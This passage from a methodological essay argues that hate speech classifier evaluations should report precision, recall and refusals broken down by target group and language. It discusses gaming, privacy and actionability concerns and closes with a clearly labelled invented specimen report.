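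Some breakdowns need no new labels. *HateCheck* labels every template sentence with its type of statement and target group, so a developer that has run the test can calculate results for each type and group with almost no extra work. Publishing only an overall score is harder to justify in such cases. New labels for real posts are expensive, and the likely harm from an undetected failure should determine how much an evaluator spends on them.

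Reporting can also reduce the total amount of testing. If fifty newspapers use the same model, the developer can run a common set of tests once instead of leaving each newspaper to repeat them. Burnell and colleagues make a similar point about organisations that investigate algorithmic bias, which often lack the resources to test systems in detail. Each newspaper would still need to test the model on a small sample of its own comments, because a developer's tests can't cover every readership.

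Another objection is that developers will game whatever figures they have to publish. A company could train its model on *HateCheck*'s templates until the gap for women disappears, without improving its performance on real posts. It could also combine a weak group with a strong one before publishing the results. But developers can game a single overall score in the same ways, with less risk that readers will notice. Fixing the categories before the test would make it harder to hide a weak group.

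Publishing test items is a harder problem because developers may later train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Publishing real posts could also compromise their authors' privacy, and a public collection of hateful posts could expose the people they target to the abuse again. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent evaluators from releasing item-by-item results.

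An evaluator can reduce these risks by publishing part of the test set and keeping the rest private. For each private post, it could release the model's answer, the reference label, the target group and the language, but not the text. Outsiders could then calculate results for any combination of group and language, although they couldn't judge whether the labels were right. An independent body with access to the private posts could check a sample of the labels and test new versions of the model.

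Burnell and colleagues also report that many researchers fear others will find flaws or biases in their systems if they release full results. This fear may explain why releases are rare, but finding those flaws is the main benefit of a release for deployers and the people a model fails to protect.

### Results that nobody acts on

A more practical objection is that nobody will read or use the extra tables. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop products based on language models, and 17 described difficulty turning test results into improvements.

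One participant, a data scientist working on content moderation, chose F1 because it was "the easiest way to have one number". Her team could have presented precision and recall separately, but she thought this would not help people understand the results. However, a classifier that misses many hateful posts can have the same F1 as one that wrongly flags many harmless ones, and a moderation team would need to respond differently to each.

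Other participants had results but no plan for using them. One team measured "groundedness", or how well a chatbot's answers matched the documents it had retrieved. A participant said she had asked colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

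Van der Maden and colleagues identify two main causes. Feedback can be too vague to suggest a change, as when a tester called a chatbot "patronizing". Even a precise score may not show whether the fault lies in the prompt, the model, its settings or the system that retrieves documents. Some participants found problems so late in development that their companies released the product anyway.

The study is small, and only one participant's product mainly did classification. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, before the current generation of models. A moderation classifier may consist of only a model, a policy prompt and a threshold, so it is often simpler than the products most participants worked on, and its errors should be easier to trace.

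These interviews are a good argument for explaining published tables, but not against breaking results down. An engineer can't tell where to look from an average recall of 80%, but can from a recall of 58% for hate against women in German. Reuel and colleagues also present the same data in two views for different readers. The default view explains each benchmark and its main caveat in plain language, and readers who want the technical settings can switch to a research view.

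Before they see the results, teams can also decide how they will respond to them. One participant linked every test to a product requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met. A platform could decide in advance that if recall for any group falls below 70%, human reviewers will take over some of those posts until the model improves.

### A specimen report for one classifier

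The two tables below show what a short report on a hate speech classifier could look like. All names and numbers are invented. The first table describes the test as a whole.

| Field | Invented entry | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a reader's comment is hate speech (yes or no) | Buyer |
| Definition | The site's full policy, attached word for word; it covers sex, religion, ethnicity, immigration status, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity | Moderators and researchers |
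| Model and version | ExampleMod 2.3, tested on 12 October 2026 | Engineer |
| Prompt and settings | Full prompt attached; temperature 0; one comment per request | Engineer |
| Data source and date | Random comments from two news sites in September 2026, selected from those that matched a word list for each group | Buyer and researchers |
| Human labels | Three people per comment, unanimous on 85%; the majority label counts as correct | Researchers |
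| Refusals | The comment stays up, so a refusal counts as "not flagged" | Moderation manager |
| Worst cell | Women, German: 58% recall | Regulator and senior managers |
| Agreed response | If recall in any cell is below 70%, human reviewers check all refusals in that cell and the supplier investigates | Moderation manager and supplier |

The second table gives the results for each cell, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The refusals column gives the number of hateful comments the model refused to label, then the number of harmless ones.

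| Cell | Comments | Hate rate | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, English | 2,000 | 10% | 74% (68–79%) | 86% (81–90%) | 3.3% | 4 / 6 |
| Women, German | 2,000 | 9% | 65% (58–72%) | 58% (50–65%) | 3.0% | 31 / 12 |
| Muslims, English | 2,000 | 12% | 70% (65–75%) | 87% (82–91%) | 5.0% | 6 / 9 |
| Muslims, German | 2,000 | 13% | 71% (66–76%) | 84% (79–88%) | 5.0% | 9 / 8 |
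| All four cells | 8,000 | 11% | 71% (68–74%) | 80% (77–82%) | 4.1% | 50 / 35 |
| Main reader | Researchers | Buyer | Moderation manager | Regulator and groups facing abuse | Free-speech groups and users | Engineer |

The classifier is 94% accurate overall, but its recall for hate against women in German is only 58%. Breaking recall down by target alone or language alone shows only part of the problem, since recall is 73% for all hate against women and 73% for all hate in German.

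A regulator or women's organisation could see from the recall column that the classifier misses about two in five hateful comments in that cell. The interval shows that true recall could be anywhere from 50% to 65%, so the gap from the other cells is too large to be chance. An evaluator that smoothed the results would need to publish these unsmoothed figures too.

The refusals column shows a problem that the engineer could address immediately. The classifier missed 76 hateful comments in the worst cell, including 31 that it refused to label. If human reviewers checked every refusal and judged it correctly, recall would rise from 58% to 75%. They would read only 43 extra comments for every 2,000 in that cell. The engineer could then examine the other 45 missed comments to see whether the prompt, the policy or the model was responsible.

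A buyer could use the hate rate to adapt the figures to its own site. On comments about women in English, precision is 74% when 10% of the comments are hateful. If 1% were hateful on the buyer's site and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 21%. The site would need enough reviewers to handle roughly four false alarms for every correct flag, or have to accept many wrongful removals.

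The data source also warns that real recall could be lower than the table shows, because the evaluator used word lists to find the comments.

The full test requires 24,000 human judgements, which may be too expensive for a small newspaper. But if the supplier has published these tables, the newspaper can check the most worrying result on its own comments. If hate is about as common in those comments as in the full test, labelling about 400 to 450 random comments about women in each language would give the newspaper roughly a four in five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 86% and 58%.
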